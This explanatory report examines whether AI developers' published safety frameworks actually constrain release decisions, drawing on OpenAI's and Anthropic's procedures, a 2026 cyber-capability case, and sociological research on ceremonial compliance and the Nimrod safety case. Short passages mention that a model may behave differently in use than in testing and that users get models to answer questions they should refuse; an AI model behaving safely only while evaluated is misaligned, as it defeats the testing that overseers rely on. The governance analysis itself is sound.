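# When AI developers' safety procedures constrain decisions and when they become ceremony

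## What are AI developers' safety procedures, and when does one constrain a decision?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and sometimes while still training them. A safety procedure is a prescribed step in deciding what to do with the results, such as a review, a sign-off, an audit or a report to the board. Most leading developers publish their procedures in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, the safeguards those capabilities require and the people who decide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the frameworks as tests and risk-reduction measures that developers intend to implement as their models become more capable.

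A developer's safety framework states what the company intends to do. The company writes the framework, applies it to its own products and can rewrite it. A procedure in it may change what the company does, or it may mainly show other people that the company is careful. Sociologists have studied that difference in other kinds of organization for about fifty years.

### How the frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul agreed to publish one, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve included the best-known laboratories, the South Korean internet company Naver and the chipmaker Nvidia. Bengio and colleagues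 note that the number more than doubled during 2025.

The twelve differ in what they promise. All of them include some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party. Only nine give conditions for stopping a release, and only eight give conditions for stopping development, by the count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. So it is more common for a company to promise that someone will watch than to state what would make it stop. (The count predates a major rewrite of Anthropic's framework in February 2026.)

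Laws in California and the European Union now refer to AI developers' safety frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a second one to cover its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said its older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### From a capability test to a release decision

That older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the clearest steps. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and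 a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. The scores alone don't determine the group's conclusion, because it also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

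If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It covers the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

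The group can therefore make an adverse finding, meaning a result that counts against going ahead, when it judges a capability dangerous or the safeguards too weak. It does not have the final say in either case. It is also somewhat unclear who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

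OpenAI used this path in August 2026 for a model called Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after several days of tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while many other tasks waited for that security to be in place.

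By 1 September, the date of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had led the company to rate Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that label. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI still planned a broad release, but would open the strongest cyber abilities only to a limited group of testers. After a Critical finding in cybersecurity, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text does not specify those safeguards, so it is debatable how closely the partial pause matched the written halt.

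Anthropic's procedure is less closely tied to individual releases. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering the models it has released and some it uses only internally. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for training or release go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to elect directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report.

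Anthropic's policy now ties adverse findings less closely to a pause than it once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company's first framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The current policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It keeps a commitment to delay in one situation, when Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

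### The procedures inside a framework

Recent frameworks contain six main kinds of procedure. The examples below come from the developers' own documents, and the last column gives a limit in the wording of each.

| Kind of procedure | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible officer | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy | The officer shares the final decision with the chief executive |
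| Internal review group | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges test results and safeguards | Leadership can reject its recommendations |
| Board oversight | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safeguard decisions at OpenAI | Leadership makes the decisions that the committee oversees |
| Outside review | Anthropic must obtain a public review of a Risk Report that covers a model able to automate AI research, if the public version omits important information | In other cases review is optional, unless the trust asks for it |
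| Reporting of breaches | Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets an update every quarter | The company investigates itself and need not tell the public |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and not to let contracts stop them raising safety concerns | Contracts may still bar other criticism |

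Small differences in wording can change what a procedure requires. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which leaves it free not to. Anthropic's rules on outside reviewers are tighter. A reviewing organization must have no financial interest in the company, and it may publish its concerns if it leaves out confidential details. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). But under Anthropic's policy, the yearly outside check on whether the company follows that policy will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," so a company could pass it every year and still release a dangerous model.

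One reason a company might keep up a procedure that rarely alters a decision is legitimacy, which means that those it depends on, such as regulators, customers and staff, accept it as proper. Developers are open about wanting legitimacy. OpenAI puts its accountability measures under the heading "Building trust" and explains that the public, governments and other companies should be able to trust that it follows its policy. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments for an AI summit in Paris, it included the advisory group and the board committee in its list.

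Companies can reasonably seek trust through safety procedures, and a procedure that stops dangerous releases should earn some. But outsiders mostly see that a committee exists and seldom see what it changed, so a company can gain much of the legitimacy without the constraint. This is called ceremonial compliance, which means keeping up a procedure for the legitimacy it brings, with little effect on decisions.

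### A working definition

"Little effect" needs a meaning. The following definition is this report's own and does not come from the literature. A procedure's effect is the chance that a release goes ahead unchanged after an adverse finding without the procedure, minus the same chance with it:

*effect = P(unchanged release, given an adverse finding, without the procedure) − P(unchanged release, given an adverse finding, with the procedure)*

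As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's engineers find that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks. The company would release such a model unchanged 9 times in 10 without a review committee and 6 times in 10 with one. The committee's effect is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so in three cases out of ten the company delays, restricts, repairs or cancels the model because of the committee. If the company would release the model unchanged 9 times in 10 either way, the effect is zero and the committee is a ceremony. The effect could be negative if a sign-off made managers more comfortable releasing a model they would otherwise have held back.

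The definition measures how much a procedure changes decisions, not how safe the company is. A very cautious developer might release a flawed model unchanged 1 time in 10 with or without a committee. Its committee scores zero because the developer's caution left it little to prevent. The committee in the first example scores 0.3, but its developer still releases six in ten flawed models unchanged.

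Nobody can observe the same company making the same decision both with and without a safety procedure, which makes the procedure's effect hard to isolate. In the Astra case, OpenAI changed course by restricting the release and pausing training runs. But it attributed the slowdown both to the finding about Astra and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might also have restricted a model with Astra's abilities without a framework, simply to avoid being the source of a major cyberattack. The episode is good evidence that an adverse finding can come before costly changes at a large developer, but how much of the change to credit to the framework is a matter of judgement.

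### The deterrence problem

The definition has a larger gap, because it covers only what happens after an adverse finding. A procedure may affect decisions earlier, since teams that expect a review may fix a model before the reviewers see it.

Suppose two companies each build twenty models, ten of them with a serious flaw. At the first, the engineers know that the reviewers are thorough, so they repair all ten before review. At the second, the tests are too weak to detect the flaws, and the company releases all ten flawed models. Both records show twenty reviews, twenty approvals and no adverse findings. The formula cannot produce a number for either company. So when a procedure never stops anything, a list of its decisions cannot show whether it is a deterrent or a ceremony.

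Developers describe their procedures as influencing work in advance. OpenAI commits to start on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic wants its published safety goals to act as a "forcing function" for work that competes with commercial priorities, and considers this a past success of its policy. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two such goals, including one to launch several ambitious security research projects. This is equally consistent with the deterrence explanation and with Anthropic having published goals it was going to meet anyway.

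Better evidence would come from earlier in the process. Records might show that engineers fixed flaws in the weeks before a review, or that flaws became rarer after the company introduced reviews. An auditor could also submit a model with a known flaw and see whether the reviewers caught it. But the prospect of review gives engineers little reason to fix flaws if they know that management overrules the committee whenever a launch date is near.

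Four features could plausibly increase a safety procedure's effect, whether it works by stopping releases or by deterring bad ones. Each can be partly tested against research in other fields. Independence is the reviewers' freedom from the people who want the release. Resources are the staff, time, computing power and access that a real check requires. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Consequences are what happens to a release, or to a manager, after an adverse finding or a breach. External visibility is how much outsiders can learn about the finding and the company's response.

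## Why do organizations adopt procedures that they do not follow?

A company may keep paying for a review committee that nobody heeds because other people expect it to have one. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations often set up offices and procedures for this reason, whether or not these help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, the organization tends to keep it on paper and carry on working as before.

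Sociologists call the result decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does or achieves. Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy and does not carry it out. (An organization can also carry out a policy in full and get little for it, which goes by the name of means-ends decoupling.)

### From shared beliefs to paper procedures

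Meyer and Rowan start from shared beliefs about what a proper organization looks like. People expect a large employer to have a safety department, for example, and a modern manufacturer to have a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths. A myth in their sense can be true, but people take it for granted without checking whether it works in the case at hand.

Meeting such expectations gives an organization legitimacy, which helps it secure loans, funding and the commitment of its staff. An organization that ignores them looks negligent and may face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Meyer and Rowan give the example of companies that hire economists to produce statistical forecasts. Even if nobody in the company reads or believes the forecasts, they reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them as evidence that they acted prudently.

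Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, two other sociologists, explained in 1983 how such structures spread. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) summarizes their account. Governments or powerful customers may demand a structure, organizations that are unsure what to do may copy successful peers, and professionals with similar training may bring the same ideas to different employers. All three plausibly helped AI safety frameworks spread. Laws now refer to the frameworks, later developers could copy Anthropic's, and safety researchers move between companies.

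The procedure an organization is expected to adopt may not fit its work. For example, a state may require a curriculum that does not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. Expectations also conflict, because the people an organization depends on want different things. An organization could refuse the procedure, but it would lose support. It could admit that the procedure does not fit, or promise to reform it later, but that would concede that its present structure is defective.

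So the organization leaves the formal structure alone and lets people do the work as they see fit. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely. Goals become vague, and the organization focuses on activities instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a hospital focuses on whether it treats patients and tries to ignore how many it cures.

A careful inspector would document the gap between procedure and practice, so Meyer and Rowan expect such organizations to keep inspection rare or turn it into a ritual. The organizations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith." Managers assume that staff are doing their jobs, staff assume the same of managers, and boards and accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value, so the gap can persist without anyone lying. Outsiders often prefer this arrangement too, because trusting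 an accredited organization is easier than checking one.

Schools were the main example. An American school district followed detailed rules on who counted as a qualified teacher, how to classify pupils and which topics to teach. But schools played down measures of what pupils learned, and governments went on funding them almost automatically. Meyer and Rowan contrast this with the car industry. Buyers can inspect a car and a court can find it defective, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. (They were writing 25 years before federal law tied a school's standing to its test scores.)

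Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it. They also took no position on whether decoupling is bad overall; people who feel trusted may work harder behind the scenes to make things come out right. They predicted that organizations in the same industry would look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. If that is right, two AI developers with near-identical frameworks may treat the same test result quite differently.

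### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

A theory about things that organizations avoid measuring is hard to test. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac 2001) examines a case where the gap between policy and practice could be measured. In the 1980s, investors were pressing American companies to show that managers served the shareholders. One way to show this was to adopt a buyback program, a written, board-approved policy to buy a stated number of the company's own shares. Buybacks return cash to investors, which managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. But a program sets no date for the purchases, so a company can announce one and then buy few shares or none.

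Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized companies, which adopted 544 share buyback programs between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the five years before. Over the five years after adopting a program, companies bought an average of only 9% a year of the shares they could have bought under it. By a separate measure, which covered programs adopted over the previous ten years, companies left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

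They also found that companies carried out less of what they had announced when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example by chairing it or by having been there longer than most directors. Companies also did less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left programs unfinished. Westphal and Zajac infer that directors learned from one another that a program could be left unfinished, and that powerful chief executives made more use of this knowledge.

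The pattern was statistically clear, but the effects were small. Where the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, purchases were about 0.4 percentage points a year lower, against the average of 9%. Companies can also have innocent reasons not to finish a buyback, such as a shortage of cash, but the pattern remained after Westphal and Zajac allowed for cash flow, debt and share performance. Still, a company that bought nothing had usually broken no explicit promise, because the policy left the timing open. The word "may" leaves similar room in AI safety frameworks.

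Companies can benefit from announcing a procedure even if they don't follow it. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied more than 400 companies over ten years, looking at pay plans meant to tie executives' rewards to long-term results. Companies never granted any shares under 54% of these plans, but share prices could still rise when a plan was announced. Adopting a plan on paper also made companies less likely to adopt reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control of the board, so an empty procedure can do harm by keeping a better one from being adopted.

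Investors' reactions also depended on what they believed at the time, much as Meyer and Rowan's first step would suggest. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) recounts Zajac and Westphal's finding that investors reacted negatively to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and positively after that. The change coincided with a shift in shared ideas about how companies should behave.

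Timing also mattered for the pay plans. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to intend to carry out their plans, while later ones may have been seeking legitimacy. Timing is a weak guide to which AI safety frameworks to trust, though. The pattern would favor the first few over those that followed the Seoul summit, but Anthropic, which published first, has since loosened its commitment to pause.

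### When talk replaces action

The buyback companies mainly had one audience to please, but many organizations have several audiences that want incompatible things. The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson built his account around that problem in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). He treats talk, decisions and actions as separate things that an organization produces. He argues that an organization under conflicting demands can use each one to satisfy a different group, although we normally expect talk to lead to a decision and the decision to lead to action.

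Suppose a city council faces residents who want less traffic and businesses that want a new road. The council publishes a plan for a greener city, votes for a target to cut car journeys, and builds the road. It has answered the residents with talk (the plan) and a decision (the vote), and the businesses with action. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the plan and the road are disconnected. Brunsson argues that the plan may even help the road get built, because residents who have won a vote put less pressure on the council.

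Hypocrisy in this technical sense does not require anyone to be insincere. The council's planners may believe everything in the plan while its engineers continue building the road. Brunsson also thought this kind of hypocrisy could be useful, since an organization that tried to act on every demand might be unable to act at all.

If Brunsson is right, an AI developer that makes a bolder safety commitment could sometimes be less cautious in practice. The commitment would satisfy regulators and worried staff while the company released its models as fast as customers and investors wanted. Brunsson's argument also implies that a committee's decision is not enough to show that a procedure worked, without evidence of whether the engineers then delayed or changed the model.

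### Faking it and muddling through

The theories so far leave it unclear whether anyone intends the gap. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen tried to distinguish deliberate decoupling from unplanned decoupling. They studied corporate social responsibility (a company's efforts on matters such as labor conditions and the environment) at 17 multinationals. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union officials, between late 2005 and early 2007.

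All 17 companies had adopted policies on social responsibility. The researchers grouped companies of similar size in the same industry into pairs and threes, so that each group had at least one company that carried out its policies consistently and one that did so less consistently. They then looked for combinations of conditions that went with each outcome.

One of those conditions was information asymmetry, meaning that managers know much more than outsiders about what the company does. To measure it, the researchers asked outsiders to score companies and compared their scores with a professional rating agency's. Outsiders scored banks and food companies far higher than the agency did, which suggests that they could not see what those companies were doing.

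| Outcome | Outside the company | Inside the company | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking it | Outsiders know little | Managers see little opportunity in the policy and disagree about what the company owes society | A food company, an energy company and a mining company |
| Muddling through | Outsiders are well informed but want different things | Managers disagree too | Two high-technology companies and a chemicals company |
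| Carrying out the policy for advantage | Outsiders know little | Managers see business opportunities in it | A food company and an energy company |
| Carrying out the policy by habit | Outsiders want different things | Managers agree on what the company owes society | A high-technology company, a bank and a chemicals company |

At the companies that were faking it, the social responsibility staff worked in communications or corporate relations. The policy was for show, and outsiders accused the companies of concealing how little they did. The companies that were muddling through departed from their policies unintentionally. Headquarters wrote a policy, regional and product managers interpreted it differently, and practice drifted away from it. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought its head office knew too little about conditions there.

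Crilly and colleagues found that companies did not always fake compliance when outsiders had trouble observing them. Two food companies were equally hard to observe, but one concealed its inaction while the other carried out its policy. Managers at the second thought that suppliers, communities and governments would be wary of a company they could not observe, and that real compliance would win them over. An AI developer that wants governments as customers could reason the same way.

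Each row of the table is based on only two or three companies, so these are hypotheses. They are useful because faking and muddling through call for different remedies. Disclosure should help against a company that is hiding something, but it will do less when managers cannot agree on what the policy requires and the company may not know whether it has complied.

### How a ceremony becomes real

Decoupling can last for decades, but it can also lead to its own end. András Tilcsik showed how in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting procedure, but officials from the old regime kept distributing money at their own discretion. To appear to follow the procedure, the agency hired staff who were trained in such methods and believed in them. As these recruits grew in number and influence, the agency began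 to follow the procedure in practice.

Change can also come from an organization's leaders, and much faster. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) reports on two years of observation at an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long professed to hold teachers accountable for what happened in their classrooms, but had largely left them alone. Then a new principal began to enforce accountability. Teachers lost routines they had relied on and no longer knew what she expected of them. They called the result "turmoil," and some organized against her. Meyer and Rowan had suggested that confidence and good faith hold a decoupled organization together, and Hallett's school shows how much disruption can follow when someone withdraws them.

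Enforcing a procedure does not always make people follow it as intended. Duncan and Everitt (2022) studied how school principals carried out teacher evaluations required by state law. The evaluations took place, but to spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show" that followed district policy but differed from their everyday lessons. An AI developer could similarly prepare one version of a model for reviewers and give customers another.

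Each of these cases is a single organization, so we can't tell from them how often organizations start following procedures that were ceremonial, but they suggest what to look for. In Tilcsik's agency, it mattered whom the organization hired to carry out the ceremonial procedures and whether those people later gained power. At Hallett's school, one new manager with the authority to insist on the procedures was enough.

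### How well the theory fits AI developers

Meyer and Rowan thought organizations were most likely to decouple their formal procedures from their actual work when that work is uncertain and its results are hard to appraise. They gave schools and research and development units as examples. AI developers' safety work fits that description. If no disaster follows a release, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to get around them, or the model may never have been dangerous. The goals are also partly vague. OpenAI defines severe harm numerically, but people still have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

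Outsiders cannot easily inspect AI developers' safety work. Campaigners can visit a factory, but they cannot judge an unreleased model from outside the company. Developers also keep many test details private, sometimes with good reason, because a full account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself be dangerous. Crilly and colleagues rated high-technology companies among the easiest for outsiders to observe, but that rating concerned social responsibility twenty years ago.

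Customers and investors want AI developers to release capable models soon, while regulators and many employees want caution. These conflicting demands do not always lead to decoupling between procedures and practice, because a company can sometimes design a release that gives each side part of what it wants. OpenAI's plan to release Astra broadly but restrict its strongest cyber abilities did this in action as well as in words.

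In other respects AI developers are very different from Meyer and Rowan's schools. A school district had a near monopoly and could count on its funding. An AI developer finds out within days whether its new model writes better code than a competitor's, and it loses customers if it doesn't. Little of its engineering can therefore be ceremonial.

That feedback is mostly about usefulness. Some safety failures also come to light quickly, as when users get a new model to answer questions it should refuse. Feedback on the gravest dangers is slow or absent, because the harm is rare and the company hopes it never happens. So a developer can resemble a car maker in its product work and a school in part of its safety work. The buyback study gives another reason not to rely on competition to make companies follow their procedures. The companies it covered also competed for customers and capital, but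 they still did not carry out much of their announced policy.

The other main difference is that many people at AI developers believe in the goal, and some joined because they were worried about the technology. This commitment could make it hard to ignore a procedure, since someone who thinks a model is dangerous is unlikely to stay quiet about a skipped test. But Meyer and Rowan's theory is compatible with sincere staff. Good faith lets people in a decoupled organization assume that somebody else has done the checking. People who believe in the goal also need resources to act on that belief. At the mining company that Crilly and colleagues studied, the executive in charge of compliance wanted colleagues to take safety more seriously but made no progress, because the company judged everything by financial results.

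Tilcsik's agency suggests that it is more useful to ask whether safety staff are gaining power than whether they are sincere. Signs of growing power would be that they rise to senior posts, control budgets and can delay a launch. The dispute over the fate of OpenAI's preparedness team matters because a team that loses its people or its standing cannot turn a ceremonial procedure into a working one.

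The conditions for policy-practice decoupling are present at AI developers, but probably weaker than in the schools of the 1970s. Outright faking would be risky because many employees care about the result and have the technical skill to read the test scores. It seems more likely that teams under deadline will interpret the same framework in different ways. Committed staff and quick test results also do more to ensure that a test is run than that it measures the danger.

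## Can a procedure be followed in full and still fail?

A company can run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model, if the tests do not detect the danger. This is a case of means-ends decoupling, a term that the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell introduced for policies that organizations carry out to little effect. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which set up a system to find and remedy child labor in its supply chain. Nestlé put real effort into the system, including local training, but many years later the system had not substantially reduced child labor on cocoa farms.

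*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that researchers had concentrated on policies that organizations ignore, and that policies organizations follow to little effect had become the more common and more serious problem.

### How monitoring moves the gap

The schools that Meyer and Rowan described could depart from their formal rules partly because nobody looked closely. Many organizations now face closer scrutiny from auditors, rating agencies and campaigners. Bromley and Powell expect this scrutiny to narrow the gap between policy and practice, because an inspector can check whether a company held a review. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether the review made anyone safer.

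*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes how an organization first adopts a policy for show, then feels compelled to carry it out as monitoring increases, and may still miss the goal. One example is a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources to a joint project that still failed.

Monitoring can also widen the second gap. Bromley and Powell argue that when the link between an activity and its results is hard to see, efforts to monitor the activity make organizations more complicated, keep them in constant reform and often draw resources away from their main goals. At an AI developer, for example, the best testers might spend their time documenting last year's tests for an auditor instead of devising tests for new dangers.

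A company can also keep a procedure separate from its main work. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) gives the example of auditing. Organizations create audit committees and hire audit officers, and the audits take place, but these units deal with the auditors while everyone else works much as before.

Bromley and Powell based their argument on a review of existing research, so we can't tell from it how often monitoring has this result. Monitoring is still clearly useful when it makes a company run a good test that it had been skipping.

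### Strict rules and good results

Bromley and Powell describe organizations that follow their policies but still don't achieve the goals those policies were meant to serve. In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) made the stronger claim that getting organizations to follow rules more closely can make the goals harder to achieve. He was writing about voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which certify that growers meet social and environmental rules.

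Wijen starts from opacity, the difficulty of seeing what organizations do and what results. Farming is opaque because poverty and pollution have many interacting causes, good practice differs from place to place, and shoppers cannot watch a remote farm. Some growers therefore don't know how to comply, and others only pretend to comply. The people who run a standard respond with detailed, uniform rules, backed by rewards and inspections, and they train everyone in the same best practices. This makes compliance more likely, since growers know what to do and inspectors know what to look for.

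The same uniformity can defeat the goal. Fairtrade bans child labor, but some small farmers told the scheme's critics that enforcing the ban could lower a family's income and so make its children less likely to go to school. Wijen suggests that limiting children's hours and requiring employers to provide schooling might work better in a very poor region, but a grower who tried that would be breaking the rule. If the standard let each grower decide, however, those who wanted cheap labor could use that freedom as an excuse to employ children.

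Wijen thinks standard setters can ease this dilemma but not remove it. They can think through a rule's side effects before imposing it, select and train members who share the goal, and combine a few universal rules with variants for particular settings.

His argument is conceptual. The farmers' remarks show how a ban might backfire, but they don't measure how often it does. The studies he cites reach different conclusions about whether sustainability standards work at all. He also limits the claim to fields where results are hard to see. They are easy to see in sport, so strict drug tests need not get in the way of fair play there.

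### Four companies that did or did not adapt

Athanasopoulou and colleagues studied how some companies keep the gap between means and ends small. They compared four unnamed multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 reports, news articles and web posts. They could judge whether the company had achieved its aims in 13 social responsibility projects, such as partnerships with local communities. In three cases, managers called a project a success but the people it was meant to help did not, and the researchers sided with the people over the managers.

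| | SouthMining | WaterCo | NorthMining | TobaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means and ends | Mostly small | Mostly small | Mostly large | Mostly large |
| Interviewees who stressed the role of lower-level managers | 8 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Interviewees who volunteered that social responsibility raises profits | 7 of 23 | 5 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Interviewees who volunteered that it reduces risks | 2 of 23 | 2 of 22 | 10 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

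At SouthMining and WaterCo, local managers learned what was happening in the surrounding communities and adapted their projects to it. NorthMining and TobaCo collected information centrally and used it to standardize practice across each company. They carried out their projects consistently but changed them little in response to what they learned.

The researchers connect this to what managers thought the projects were for. Managers at SouthMining and WaterCo were more inclined to assume that social responsibility would eventually benefit the company, so they felt less need to gather evidence that would convince shareholders and the media. Managers at NorthMining and TobaCo mostly saw social responsibility as protection against risk.

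Adaptation makes a company's practices harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can compare any site with the company manual if every site does the same thing, but if sites differ, the auditor has to understand the local circumstances before deciding whether a departure was sensible or just an excuse. SouthMining's head of central finance admitted that the company's many local projects might not form a consistent policy.

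Four companies are too few to show that adaptation caused the better results. A water utility and a tobacco company differ in many other ways, including how warmly a community is likely to receive their projects. The two mining companies make a fairer comparison, and there too, adaptation went with better results. All four companies ranked the outside pressures on them in the same order, with regulators first, so pressure is less likely to explain the difference.

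### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that identifies how an aircraft could cause a catastrophe, assesses each hazard and sets out how to control it. British regulations had required one for military aircraft since 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

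*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, from Parallel Project Training, reproduces the review's executive summary, which explains how this work missed the fire hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified," and the critical one, H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The defence ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable."

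The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers that the crews and engineers who knew the Nimrod aircraft best had no part in its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process and not the substance. A witness at Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a railway company's safety case was adequate.

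The Nimrod safety case is only a partial example of a procedure followed in full, because the project team did not keep to its own safety plan and QinetiQ's sign-off broke the regulations. But an auditor who checked only for the reports and signatures would have found them. The safety case may even have done harm, since Haddon-Cave thought that safety cases had given people a false sense of security.

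Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases," so that their writers would look for what could go wrong instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. British military aviation kept the safety case, and its current manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

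By his standards, Anthropic is sensible to have its own staff write its Risk Reports, but the yearly outside check on whether the company follows its procedures has the same fault he found in military audits.

### Tests that run as promised

At Nimrod, people cut corners. A model evaluation can fail even if everyone does careful and honest work. Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it uses a written exam. The model gets a low score, and the company reports the score accurately. But the exam may leave out the practical troubleshooting that a novice needs most, or the testers may have spent a week on a model that determined users will work on for months. (An exam can also exaggerate the danger, if the model knows the textbook but is no help in a laboratory.)

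A model may also behave differently in use than it did in testing. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that evaluators cannot verify that what makes a model behave safely in a test will keep it safe after release.

It helps to separate the quality of the test from the company's response to it. If we leave aside changes that a developer makes for other reasons, the chance that its procedure catches a dangerous model is:

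*P(changed release, given a dangerous model) = P(adverse finding, given a dangerous model) × P(changed release, given an adverse finding)*

In a hypothetical example, one company acts on every adverse finding, but its tests detect only 3 in 10 dangerous models, so its chance of catching one is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A second company overrides half of its adverse findings, but its tests detect 9 in 10 dangerous models, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The first company has the better reputation because it has never overruled its safety staff, but it releases a larger share of its dangerous models unchanged.

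To judge whether a developer is safe, one therefore has to ask both how good its tests are and whether it acts on the results.

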